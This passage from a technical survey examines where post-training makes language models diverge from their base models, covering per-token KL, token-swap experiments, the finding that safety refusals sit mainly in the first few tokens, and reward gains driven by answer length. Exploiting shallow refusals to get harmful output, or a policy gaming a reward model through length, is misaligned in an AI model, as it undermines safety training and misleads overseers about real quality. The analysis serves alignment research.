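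Their theorem covers SFT and DPO but not the RL step of RLHF, though it probably carries over in part. The expected policy gradient at a position is the sum, over tokens, of each token's advantage times the gradient of its probability. Step 2 limits the probability gradient whatever the training objective. The policy gradient is also small when advantages are near zero, as they are once the opening has determined the reward in the bullets-and-prose example.

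### Whether low divergence makes tuning superficial

Lin and colleagues present their comparison of chat and base models as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after tuning a model on just 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

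The map is reasonable evidence that the base model already has the knowledge, since the base model can usually supply the facts once a sentence calls for them. The map is much weaker evidence that tuning changes little. As with the bullet markers earlier, low divergence along the chat model's response shows that the base model would continue that response in much the same way, but not that it would have written the response on its own.

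In a 300-token answer, the Llama 2 percentages imply about 67 positions where the base model's first choice is a different token. Using the base model's choice at any one of them could lead to a different text, and at the early ones it usually would. Lin and colleagues report that untuned models tend to repeat the question, invent further questions or add background without answering. In the invented 200-token response from earlier, all but one of the positions, or 99.5%, would count as unshifted, even though the probability of the opening token has gone from 2% to 90%.

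Calling the shifted tokens stylistic can also be misleading. "Cannot" may determine whether the user gets an answer at all, and "However" may determine whether the answer includes an objection. The facts in that objection can then appear at unshifted positions, even though the base model would never have raised them on its own.

Fei and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-70B solved 10.0% of grade-school math problems by itself, but 46.2% when a small chat model supplied words wherever the large model was uncertain. The small model solved 25.5% alone. This fits the idea that the base model already had the ability, and suggests that words that look like style, such as "So, let's", affect whether the model uses it.

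The best support for the hypothesis that tuning is superficial comes from prompting. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation on 1,000 instructions, base models given a system prompt and three fixed examples matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat. A prompt like this gets the base model to respond like an assistant without changing its weights. Tuning may therefore be superficial in that a good prompt can imitate much of its effect, yet still change most of what a user reads.

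### Refusals and the first few tokens

Refusals are an especially clear example of text that base models readily continue but rarely start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the requests when it generated its own opening, but for only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base model Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 1.0%.

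Qi and colleagues also measured the chat models' per-token KL divergence from their base models and found it was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones, for both Llama and Gemma. They conclude that most of these models' KL budget for safety goes to the first few tokens.

That conclusion needs care, because the responses they scored were harmful answers from another model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. A chat model that nearly always refuses would almost never write them. The KL budget is an average over the policy's own responses, so such answers contribute almost nothing to it. Only the value at the first position is unaffected, because only the prompt precedes it. From the second position on, the curve shows how the two models differ partway through an answer that the chat model would have avoided. The budget may well be just as concentrated along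 actual refusals, because base models readily continue them, but showing this would require measuring KL on those refusals.

Qi and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence at later tokens of harmful answers to gaps in the training data. People who write SFT examples do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the policy produces. Once the policy opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so training has little effect on what would follow one. Unlike the gradient argument, this explanation does not require the later tokens to be predictable.

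### Divergence that persists along the response

Not every tuned model shows a falling curve. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models to assess a request's safety as part of the working they write out before answering. The KL from the starting model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but low on general data. They interpret the high KL on safety data as a deep change in how the model reasons about harmful requests.

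Their training began with SFT on responses that follow a fixed pattern: assess the request, identify the intent, justify the judgement, refuse, and redirect the user. Reinforcement learning followed, with scores from another language model as rewards. At each step of the pattern, the trained model can diverge again from what the starting model would write, so some of the sustained divergence could come from the format taught by SFT. The curve doesn't show how much comes from that format and how much from reinforcement learning.

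A sustained per-token KL curve is evidence against simple selection among likely answers. If the tuned model's own responses had a per-token KL of 0.05 nats for 1,000 tokens, the total would be 50 nats. To reach that total by selection alone, tuning would have to pick out a set of answers to which the starting model gave a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and it would be a stretch to say the model already tended to write those.

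Even without any safety training, reasoning models also differ from ordinary chat models. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models disagree on the most likely token. An instruction-tuned model and its base disagreed less as the response went on, and disagreement stayed low, as in Lin and colleagues' study. When the paper compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, with 1.5B models that had no reasoning training, disagreement first fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there.

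Much of this disagreement came at the start of sentences, and the rate fell from about 40% to 15% over the first several tokens of a sentence. Common words at the points of disagreement included "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", each of which can change the direction of the reasoning. The model thus creates new openings throughout its response, while an ordinary chat answer may have one main opening followed by a fairly predictable continuation.

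The difference in size does not explain the rise along the response, because a 1.5B reasoning model with similar training data agreed closely with the 32B model throughout. Size may contribute to the pattern within sentences, which appeared in all three comparisons with the 32B model, including the one with the 1.5B model, but not between the instruction-tuned model and its base.

### Separating a word from its position

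Lists of high-divergence words can mislead when divergence depends so strongly on position. If KL is high at the start of every response, any word that usually comes first will have a high average KL. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a word's mean KL into a position baseline and a remainder specific to the word.

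One way to calculate a word's baseline is to take the average KL across all responses at each position where the word occurs, then average over its occurrences. In an invented example, "Sure" occurs 90 times at position 1, where the average KL is 3.0 nats, and 10 times at position 40, where it is 0.1, so its baseline is 2.71. If the mean KL where "Sure" occurs is 2.80, only 0.09 nats are specific to the word. A bold marker with a mean of 1.10 and a baseline of 0.20 has 0.90 nats specific to it, ten times as much as "Sure", despite its lower mean.

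Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy that had safety instructions in its prompt. They measured symmetric KL, which takes both directions into account, on the uninstructed model's answers to 500 harmful requests. Divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. The ten words with the highest average divergence included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly", "Title" and the marker for bold text. The early peak did not explain most of the KL on these words. Since the uninstructed model wrote the text, these are mostly words that the instructed copy would have been less likely to produce. If a chat model had written the text, high-divergence words would more often be ones that tuning had made more likely.

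The method is unreliable for the first word of a response. Full-vocabulary KL depends on the preceding text and not on the token that comes next, so for a given prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry" have the same KL at the first position. A large remainder for "Sure" there means that the prompts that lead to it have higher KL than other prompts. If almost every response opens with the same word, that word also largely determines the baseline, which pushes its remainder towards zero. Reporting sampled log-ratios, which do depend on the word chosen, alongside the split would help with both problems.

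### Comparisons that leave out SFT

Most of these studies cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because the chat model also went through SFT. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of RL. It compares an instruction-tuned model before and after an RL run, using the same prompt both times.

| Comparison | Difference between the two models | Text scored |
|---|---|---|
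| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-Chat | SFT and RLHF | Chat model's greedy answers |
| Lin and colleagues, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct | SFT | Chat model's greedy answers |
| Fei and colleagues | SFT and preference training | Chat model's answers |
| Qi and colleagues | SFT and preference training | Harmful answers from a third model |
| Li and colleagues, reasoning against non-reasoning | Reasoning training and model size | Reasoning model's greedy answers |
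| Sun and colleagues | SFT, then RL | Safety and general datasets |
| Fu and colleagues | A safety prompt | Answers from the model without the prompt |
| Ma and colleagues | RL | Greedy answers from the model without the added prompt |

Ma and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and prompted them to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The RL run rewarded either the correct decision or a safe reply. The KL between the trained and untrained versions spread beyond the first few tokens across the early part of the response, peaked near where the decision usually comes, and then faded. They take this as evidence that RL mainly changed the assessment and the decision.

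The choice of text weakens that interpretation. They scored both versions on a reply that the instruction-tuned model had written without the added prompt, so it had no instruction to include an assessment or a decision. They located the decision by its usual position in other responses, so the peak falls where a decision would normally appear, in a text that probably does not contain one. Scoring the trained model's own responses would show whether the divergence falls on the assessment.

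This run also differs from standard RLHF. Its starting models had already been post-trained, so the reference is a later checkpoint than an SFT model. Its reward came from a rule or a harmfulness classifier instead of a model trained on preference comparisons.

Using an SFT model instead of the base model as the reference would probably shrink the early peak in the chat-model comparisons. A base model needs the first few tokens of an answer to identify the text as an assistant's, while an SFT model predicts an assistant's answer from the start. The Vicuna and Mistral results support this, since SFT alone produced a map much like Llama-2-Chat's, but they don't show where RLHF moves probability after SFT.

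## Swapping tokens to test whether the high-divergence positions matter

Measuring divergence shows where two models' predictions differ, but not whether the differences affect the result. Two models could differ sharply over whether to write "so" or "thus" and still reach the same answer. To test whether the differences matter, a researcher can generate a response with one model, take single tokens from the other wherever their predictions diverge, and score the response. Fei and colleagues did something close to this when they used a small chat model to supply words to a large base model. The Qwen Pilot Team made the test systematic in *Sparse but Critical* and called it cross-sampling.

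### How cross-sampling works

One model, the primary, writes by default. The other, the intervention model, supplies tokens only at selected positions.

1. Give both models the prompt and the response so far, and compute the divergence between their next-token distributions. The Qwen Pilot Team uses JS divergence, the symmetric measure that cannot exceed log 2.
2. If the divergence is above a threshold ε, sample the next token from the intervention model. Otherwise, sample it from the primary.
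3. Add the token to the response, so that both models condition on it from then on.
4. After k swaps, stop swapping and let the primary model finish the response alone.
5. Score the response, then return to the text as it stood after the k-th swap and continue swapping, to see what a larger k does.

In the forward direction, the base model is the primary and the tuned model intervenes, which tests whether a few of the tuned model's tokens are enough to reproduce its performance. In the reverse direction, the tuned model is the primary and the base model intervenes, which tests whether the tuned model's performance depends on those tokens.

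Many swaps leave the text unchanged because the intervention model samples the same token the primary model would have used. The team therefore counts effective swaps, which change the token, separately from total swaps.

Part of the outcome is guaranteed. With a threshold of zero, the intervention model writes every token on which the two models differ at all, so the mixed text has exactly that model's distribution and must match its score. The informative result is how few swaps it takes to get there. If the rule uses KL(primary ‖ intervention) instead of JS, the chain rule gives a limit:

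KL(mixed ‖ intervention) ≤ ε × (average number of positions left to the primary).

In the invented 200-token example, with the reference as the primary model, the RLHF policy as the intervention model and a threshold of 0.1 nats, only the opening token passes the threshold. Swapping that token cuts the text's divergence from the policy to 0.24 nats, down from 2.40. The formula guarantees only a value below 19.9 nats, which is too loose to replace the experiment.

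### Where two RLVR models differ from their base

The team mainly studied two RLVR models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO, and DAPO with a looser recipe of the same name, which drops the KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. The team had each model answer problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and compared it with the base model token by token on those answers.

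Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain why divergence stayed near zero at most of its positions. The two models differ in more than one setting, so the team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, changing only the upper limit on updates. With the tighter limit, fewer positions diverged noticeably, but the largest divergences were larger.

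On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to the choice of an approach, and the late rise to answer formatting and the decision to stop. Individual responses were much less regular, with spikes throughout.

A word's identity was a poor predictor of whether its divergence would be high. Low-divergence positions were mostly numerals, operators and other structural parts of mathematical expressions, while high-divergence positions had more function words and reasoning terms. But "the" was among the most frequent high-divergence tokens even though its divergence was low at the great majority of its occurrences. Any very common word will rank high in a raw count, so a list of divergent words should give the share of each word's occurrences above the threshold.

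Even where the models diverged, the RLVR model's top token was usually one the base model already ranked highly. At positions with JS above 0.1, it was in the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. About 30% of these tokens already ranked first in the base model and had only changed in probability. For DAPO, about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. The team points out that these few cases may still matter for accuracy.

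An SFT version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek R1, had more high-divergence positions than the DAPO model. Its divergence was higher along the whole response, and more of its tokens came from outside the base model's top three. The team concludes that sparsity is not a general property of fine-tuning. But the source of the text may matter as much as the algorithm, because this SFT model learned to imitate another model's writing, whereas RL reinforces answers that the policy itself produced. SFT on the model's own correct answers might be sparse too.

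### What the swaps did to accuracy

On AIME 2024, swapping about 38 of SimpleRL's tokens into each base model response raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which is SimpleRL's level. Swapping about 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL response lowered SimpleRL to the base model's original accuracy. DAPO's gain was twice as large, and recovering or erasing it took several times as many swaps.

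| Model and exam | Direction | Total swaps | Effective swaps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 75 | 38 (3.9% of tokens) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 51 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Forward | 410 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 258 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
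| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Forward | 26 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 53 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Forward | 326 | 230 (6.5%) | about 5% | over 33% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 261 | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

With 13 changed tokens on AIME 2025, the base model scored above SimpleRL's 12.7%. The team suggests that mixing the two models' tokens may avoid some of the RL model's mistakes. The test used 30 problems with 32 samples each, so the margin could also be noise.

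Accuracy rose steadily with the number of forward swaps and fell just as steadily with reverse swaps. The team infers that the gain is spread over many decisions along the response. But the curves are averages over all the problems, so they would also rise smoothly if each problem depended on a single token that came early in some responses and late in others.

The team also replaced tokens at random positions with the RL model's choices, which improved accuracy only slowly. This comparison counts total swaps, but the two models agree at most positions, so a random swap usually inserts the token the base model would have written anyway. Matching the number of swaps that change the token would be a fairer test of whether the divergence threshold finds the positions that matter.

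High divergence was also an uncertain guide to which tokens training should emphasize. The team reran DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice, once with extra weight on the tokens whose distributions had just changed most and once with extra weight on those that had changed least. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with one weighting and to 44.9% with the other.

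### Whether the choice of token matters

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a seemingly stricter version with greedy decoding. They generated text from the base model, substituting the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. Across four pairs of models, this changed 1% to 4% of tokens and reproduced the RL model's score exactly. The important result is how few tokens changed. The exact match was guaranteed, because a text in which every token is the RL model's first choice is the RL model's greedy output.

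Inserting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens at these positions did no better than leaving the base model's output unchanged, and often did worse, so changing the text there is not enough to improve results. Another test used the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the RL model for one 7B pair, came close for another and helped considerably for the remaining two. Much of the useful change therefore occurs where the base model's entropy is high.

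A better control is to make the base model always use its own most likely token at the same positions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a copy they trained with GRPO, without SFT, on 120 AIME problems with 16 samples each. Their swap rule takes the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, about 4% of positions, and samples from the base model everywhere else.

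| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's top token at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| The RL model's top token at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The swaps recover 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Every swapped response opens with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, and forcing that word alone recovers 35%. With the opening held fixed, the RL model's later choices add another 5.2 points, while committing to the base model's own top tokens adds only 1.5. So most of the benefit of the later swaps comes from the particular tokens the RL model picks. Zhang and colleagues made the base model more decisive in general by sampling responses with probability proportional to the fourth power of their base probability, but found no consistent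 gain on AIME.

Swapping a small share of tokens can make responses much longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model's own responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's averaged 6,504. With swaps, the average was 6,217, even though the base model still wrote 96% of the tokens.

A small number of swaps is only weak evidence that the base model already had the ability, though researchers often read it as proof. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes fewer than 10 bits to specify, and 38 choices between two plausible tokens can carry up to 38 bits. In principle, the intervention model could be doing the decisive reasoning and passing it on through its choices. This concern is greatest when the intervention model is larger than the base model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a 0.6B base model recovered most of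 the ability of an 8B reasoning model when the larger model wrote about 8% of the tokens, but some of that gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

Repeated sampling is better evidence because it involves no second model. With 16 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 30% of the AIME problems at least once, more than the RL model solved in an average single attempt. The RL model solved 40% with the same number of attempts, so 16 samples from the base model do not account for everything the RL model solved.

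### Reward models trained on the start of a response

All of these swap tests use models trained with a checker. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, used preference data, which is closer to RLHF. They cut both responses in every preference pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens and trained reward models on the shortened responses. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses.

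On the Skywork preference dataset, a reward model trained on full responses scored 75.85%, and one trained on only the first 40% of each response scored 76.35%. With the first 25%, the score fell to 69.92%. Results were similar on a dataset of human-written answers, with 70.1% for full responses and 69.9% for the first 40%, so the effect is unlikely to come only from the way language models write.

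Qi, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the signal separating good responses from bad ones is concentrated in the early tokens. But the total accuracy on Skywork stayed steady only because two large changes cancelled out. Between full length and 40%, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Reasoning also drove the increase on another dataset, from 66.0% to 69.7%, where all the other categories fell. On UltraFeedback, a third dataset, the total fell by two points. The ten-point drop on chat, the category nearest to everyday RLHF, shows that the reward model did lose some useful signal.

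Even a stable score would not show that the later tokens are unimportant to people. The same writer usually produces the whole response, so the quality of the beginning predicts the quality of the rest, and a reward model can rank the pair from the beginnings alone. Cutting 60% of the tokens from both responses also preserves their relative length, so a reward model can learn to favour longer answers as well from the truncated data as from the full data.

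The policy results follow the same pattern. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the truncated Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline. The length-corrected win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses, 24.9% after training on responses cut to 40% of their length, and 21.1% after training on responses cut to 25%. The researchers warn that training on truncated data may improve such metrics while moving a model further from what people value.

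### Using the DPO model only where it diverges

In the same study, Qi, Qiu and colleagues took a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO and measured its per-token KL from the SFT checkpoint it started from, which excludes the effect of SFT. KL was high in the first tokens and fell steeply as the response went on. Preference training, at least with DPO, therefore adds its own early peak, so the one in the chat-model comparisons is not due to SFT alone.

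They then combined the two models, first by sampling the first t tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the SFT model. They also ran a forward swap test with no cap on swaps, sampling from the DPO model only where its KL from the SFT model exceeded a threshold b. As a baseline, they multiplied the DPO model's log-ratio by a constant a at every position, so that a = 0 gives the SFT model and a = 1 gives the DPO model.

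Positions where the SFT model supplies the next token add nothing to the KL, so under the first rule the total is the DPO model's per-token KL summed over the first t positions.

On 1,000 instructions, both rules got more reward than the baseline at the same KL. The paper plots this for KL totals of up to about 20 nats but gives no figures for the size of the advantage. The result supports the view that much of the DPO model's reward comes from its early, high-divergence choices, but it also depends on the baseline, which scales every log-ratio by the same constant. For a given reward function, no policy can get more reward at the same KL than the reward-tilted reference described earlier, so the two rules could beat the baseline only because it falls short of that optimum.

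The scores came from a reward model, with no human judges, and that reward model comes from the same project as the DPO model. If the DPO model's early tokens start a format that the reward model scores too highly, the rules would recover that excess reward too.

### Why sparse does not mean superficial

RLVR shows that a change confined to a few tokens can be more than cosmetic. SimpleRL tripled the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, as judged by an answer checker, while leaving more than 98% of positions nearly unchanged. Some of such a gain can come from form, since a base model may fail to state a final answer where the checker looks for it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 12% of ordinary base-model samples on AIME contained no final answer. If the 4B model omitted answers at the same rate, and those responses would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, its accuracy would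 have been about 11.4% instead of 10.0%, still far below the RL model's 19.3%.

Forcing "Alright" alone gave a third of the improvement, so a word that looks like style can affect the substance of an answer, as with "cannot" in the chat-model comparisons.

The share of KL at high-divergence positions cannot distinguish reward-model flaws from real gains. In the bullets-and-prose example, all the divergence is at the opening token whether bulleted answers are better or the reward model merely overrates them. The divergence caused by a flaw can also be spread across many tokens, as when a policy favours a certain adjective wherever it fits.

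Extending these swap results from RLVR to RLHF with a learned reward model is an inference, and the numbers may not carry over. In RLVR, the checker's reward depends only on the final answer, and a few choices can determine the path to it. A learned reward model's score can also depend on tone, length and word choice, which a policy can keep adjusting throughout a response. The RLVR models here also started from a base model, while RLHF usually starts from an SFT model that already opens its answers like an assistant.

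The DPO results make it plausible that preference training in general concentrates divergence early in the response, but none of these studies swaps tokens between an SFT model and a PPO policy trained on a learned reward. Such a test would need human judges as well as the reward model, because swaps that restore the reward score may not restore the quality of the response.

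## How much of the divergence and the reward gain is length

Length is the easiest change to measure in an RLHF policy, because it only requires counting tokens. Working out how much of the divergence comes from length is harder, because a policy can lengthen its answers in several ways, and each produces a different pattern in the per-token KL.

### Three ways to write a longer answer

The simplest way for a policy to write longer responses is to lower the probability of the stop token at every position. This adds a small amount of KL divergence at each one.

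A policy can also influence the length of an answer early. An opening that announces ten tips leads to a longer answer than one that announces three. The divergence occurs at the announcement, as in the earlier example of the five tips.

A policy can favour words that keep a text going, such as a comma where the reference model would put a full stop, or "Additionally" at the start of a sentence. Each of these choices adds a little KL. A longer answer has room for more of them, whatever made it longer, so some of its KL is a result of its length rather than a cause.

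The stop token's share can be calculated exactly. At a position where the policy stops with probability p and the reference with probability q,

per-token KL = [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + (1 − p) · KL_continue,

where KL_continue is the divergence between the two models' choices of token, given that both continue. Summing the bracket over the policy's own responses gives the divergence due to stopping. Early commitments and word choices are in the other term.

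One could test which of these causes the extra length by sampling from the policy while giving the stop token its reference-model probability at every position. If the answers shrink to the reference model's length, the policy's lower stop probability caused the difference. If they stay long, the cause is the opening or the wording.

### What a lower stop probability costs

Suppose the reference model stops with probability 0.01 at every position, the policy stops with probability 0.005, and the two agree on everything else. Mean length is one divided by the stop probability, so it doubles from 100 tokens to 200. The KL at each position is

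0.005 · log(0.005/0.01) + 0.995 · log(0.995/0.99) = 0.00155 nats.

Over an average of 200 positions, this comes to 0.31 nats.

When stop probabilities are small, multiplying the mean length by m adds about m − 1 − log m nats of KL divergence. This depends only on the ratio, so any doubling, such as from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, adds 0.31 nats. Tripling the length adds 0.90 nats, and a tenfold increase adds 6.7.

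Doubling every answer this way adds about a tenth of the 3.20 nats that one opening token added in the earlier 200-token example. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, none of the 200 positions would count as high-divergence.

When a policy lengthens its responses through an early choice, such as format, the KL divergence is concentrated at that choice. Suppose prose answers average 60 tokens, bulleted answers average 260, and the reference model uses bullets 20% of the time, which again gives a mean of 100. To reach a mean of 200 tokens by changing only the format, the policy has to use bullets 70% of the time. This produces a KL divergence of 0.58 nats, all of it at the opening of the response.

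### The reward slope that doubles length

The optimal-policy formula shows how strongly the reward must favour length to produce the lower stop probability. Suppose the reward rises by a for each token and depends on nothing else. The formula multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(reward/β), which here is a factor of exp(a/β) for every token. The reference model continues with probability 0.99, so the optimal policy continues with probability

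1 − p = 0.99 · exp(a/β).

Setting p to 0.005 gives a = β · log(0.995/0.99), or about 0.005β per token. With β = 0.04, an extra 100 tokens would need to raise the reward by only 0.02.

The optimal length rises faster and faster with the slope:

| Reward per token | Optimal stop probability | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 0.0025β | 0.0075 | 133 |
| 0.005β | 0.0050 | 199 |
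| 0.0075β | 0.0025 | 393 |
| 0.009β | 0.0011 | 952 |
| 0.01005β or more | no optimum | no limit |

The limit in the last row follows from how the penalty works. Training code usually gives the reward at the end of a response and applies the KL penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The log-ratio for continuing is largest when the policy never stops, where it equals log(1/0.99) = 0.01005. The penalty for one more token therefore cannot exceed about 0.01β. If each extra token raises the reward by more than that, a longer answer always scores better, and the penalty no longer bounds length.

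### Memoryless stopping and length caps

This derivation assumes that the chance of stopping is the same at every position. Real models almost always stop at the end of a sentence or section. This affects where the divergence occurs more than its total. If sentences have 20 tokens, and the chance of stopping after each one falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the mean length again doubles from 100 to 200. The divergence is 0.37 nats, spread over an average of ten sentence endings.

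A more serious problem is that a real model's answers to one prompt vary less in length than memoryless stopping implies. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers per question from an SFT model and kept the longest, which raised the mean length from 100 tokens to 141. With memoryless stopping, the longest of eight would average 272 tokens, or about 220 under their 256-token sampling limit.

If the lengths instead follow a bell curve, a mean of 141 tokens for the longest of eight answers implies a standard deviation σ of about 29 tokens. Raising the mean length by d tokens then adds d²/(2σ²) nats of KL divergence and requires a reward slope of β·d/σ² per token. Doubling the length would add about 6 nats and require a slope of 0.12β, and an optimum would exist at any slope. The true divergence from doubling this model's answer length probably lies between 0.31 and 6 nats, since a bell curve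 gives too little probability to very long answers.

A hard cap on length guarantees that an optimum exists, but the cap largely determines how long the optimal policy's responses are. In the memoryless example with a slope of 0.02β and a cap of 400 tokens, these responses average 354 tokens, and half of them reach the cap.

A length cap used only in training may also fail to keep answers short afterwards. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a limit of 156 tokens on the dataset behind the 141-token figure, but its answers averaged 230 tokens when they tested it with a limit of 256. This is probably because the policy isn't trained to end an answer when the cap cuts it off. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model trained by RL to reason gave responses nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, for little extra reward.

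### How much of the reward gain comes from length

In the founding study of length in RLHF, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama-7B with a KL coefficient of 0.04, using three datasets. WebGPT contains questions with human preferences between long answers. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes in place of preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse reply.

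Comparing SFT and PPO answers of similar length shows how much of the reward gain came from length. The answers are grouped by length into 20-token ranges, and the average SFT reward in each range is subtracted from the average PPO reward. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each range, is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that remains when length is held roughly equal.

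| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all the reward gain came from longer answers. On Stack, a larger share of the gain came from something other than length, partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit.

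A weakness of the WebGPT figure is that SFT and PPO answers rarely had the same length, so few groups allow a direct comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which brought the lengths closer. The non-length share on WebGPT was still small, at 15%.

Grouping by length can also compare answers to questions that need different amounts of detail. A 150-token SFT answer may belong to a question that needs 150 tokens, while a PPO answer of the same length may belong to a simpler one. Comparing answers of similar length to the same prompt would remove this problem. Even a reward gain that disappears at equal length can be a real improvement if the additional tokens hold useful information, so the non-length share of the gain doesn't measure whether the answers got better.

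### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula whose reward was highest at a target length and fell in proportion to the distance from it. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They measured quality with simulated judges, language models that stand in for human annotators, and warned that these judges may themselves favour longer answers.

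The table gives each policy's win rate against the SFT model, with its mean length in tokens in brackets:

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

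The length reward, which ignored the content of answers, nearly matched the learned reward on all three datasets. The simulated judges could therefore detect very little added benefit from a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

Length-only training must have improved something besides length. On WebGPT and RLCD, it produced shorter answers than picking the longest of eight, but its answers won 8 and 12 percentage points more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the SFT model, so a policy that produces more tokens at a low KL has to fill them with plausible detail. The runs without a penalty fit this explanation on two datasets, where the answers were much longer but the win rate was close to 50%. On Stack, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

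Picking the longest of eight answers may also be an unfair baseline, because it selects the most rambling answer to each question, while training towards a moderate target length does not.

### Tripling the KL coefficient

If the KL penalty limits length, raising its coefficient should shorten the answers. Singhal and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.12, and found that training did not converge at larger values. Mean length fell from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT and from 257 to 250 on Stack, but rose from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Reward fell on all three, and the policies trained with the higher coefficient won 43% to 45% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policies.

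If lengths follow a bell curve and reward rises with length at a constant rate, tripling the KL penalty β should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT the increase fell by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it fell from 54 to 47, though the cap limited both figures, and on RLCD it did not fall. The share of the reward gain not due to length stayed low on WebGPT and fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD. The policies moved less under the stronger penalty, but they did not shift towards features other than length.

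The size of the reward slope helps explain why. On WebGPT, about 0.80 of the reward gain came with 130 additional tokens, or 0.006 per token. With β = 0.04, that is 0.15β per token, which is 15 times the slope at which the penalty stops bounding length under memoryless stopping and more than the 0.12β that would double the length under the bell curve. This estimate is probably too high because it treats the whole length-related gain as an effect of length, but it would have to be about 15 times too high to change the conclusion for the memoryless case.

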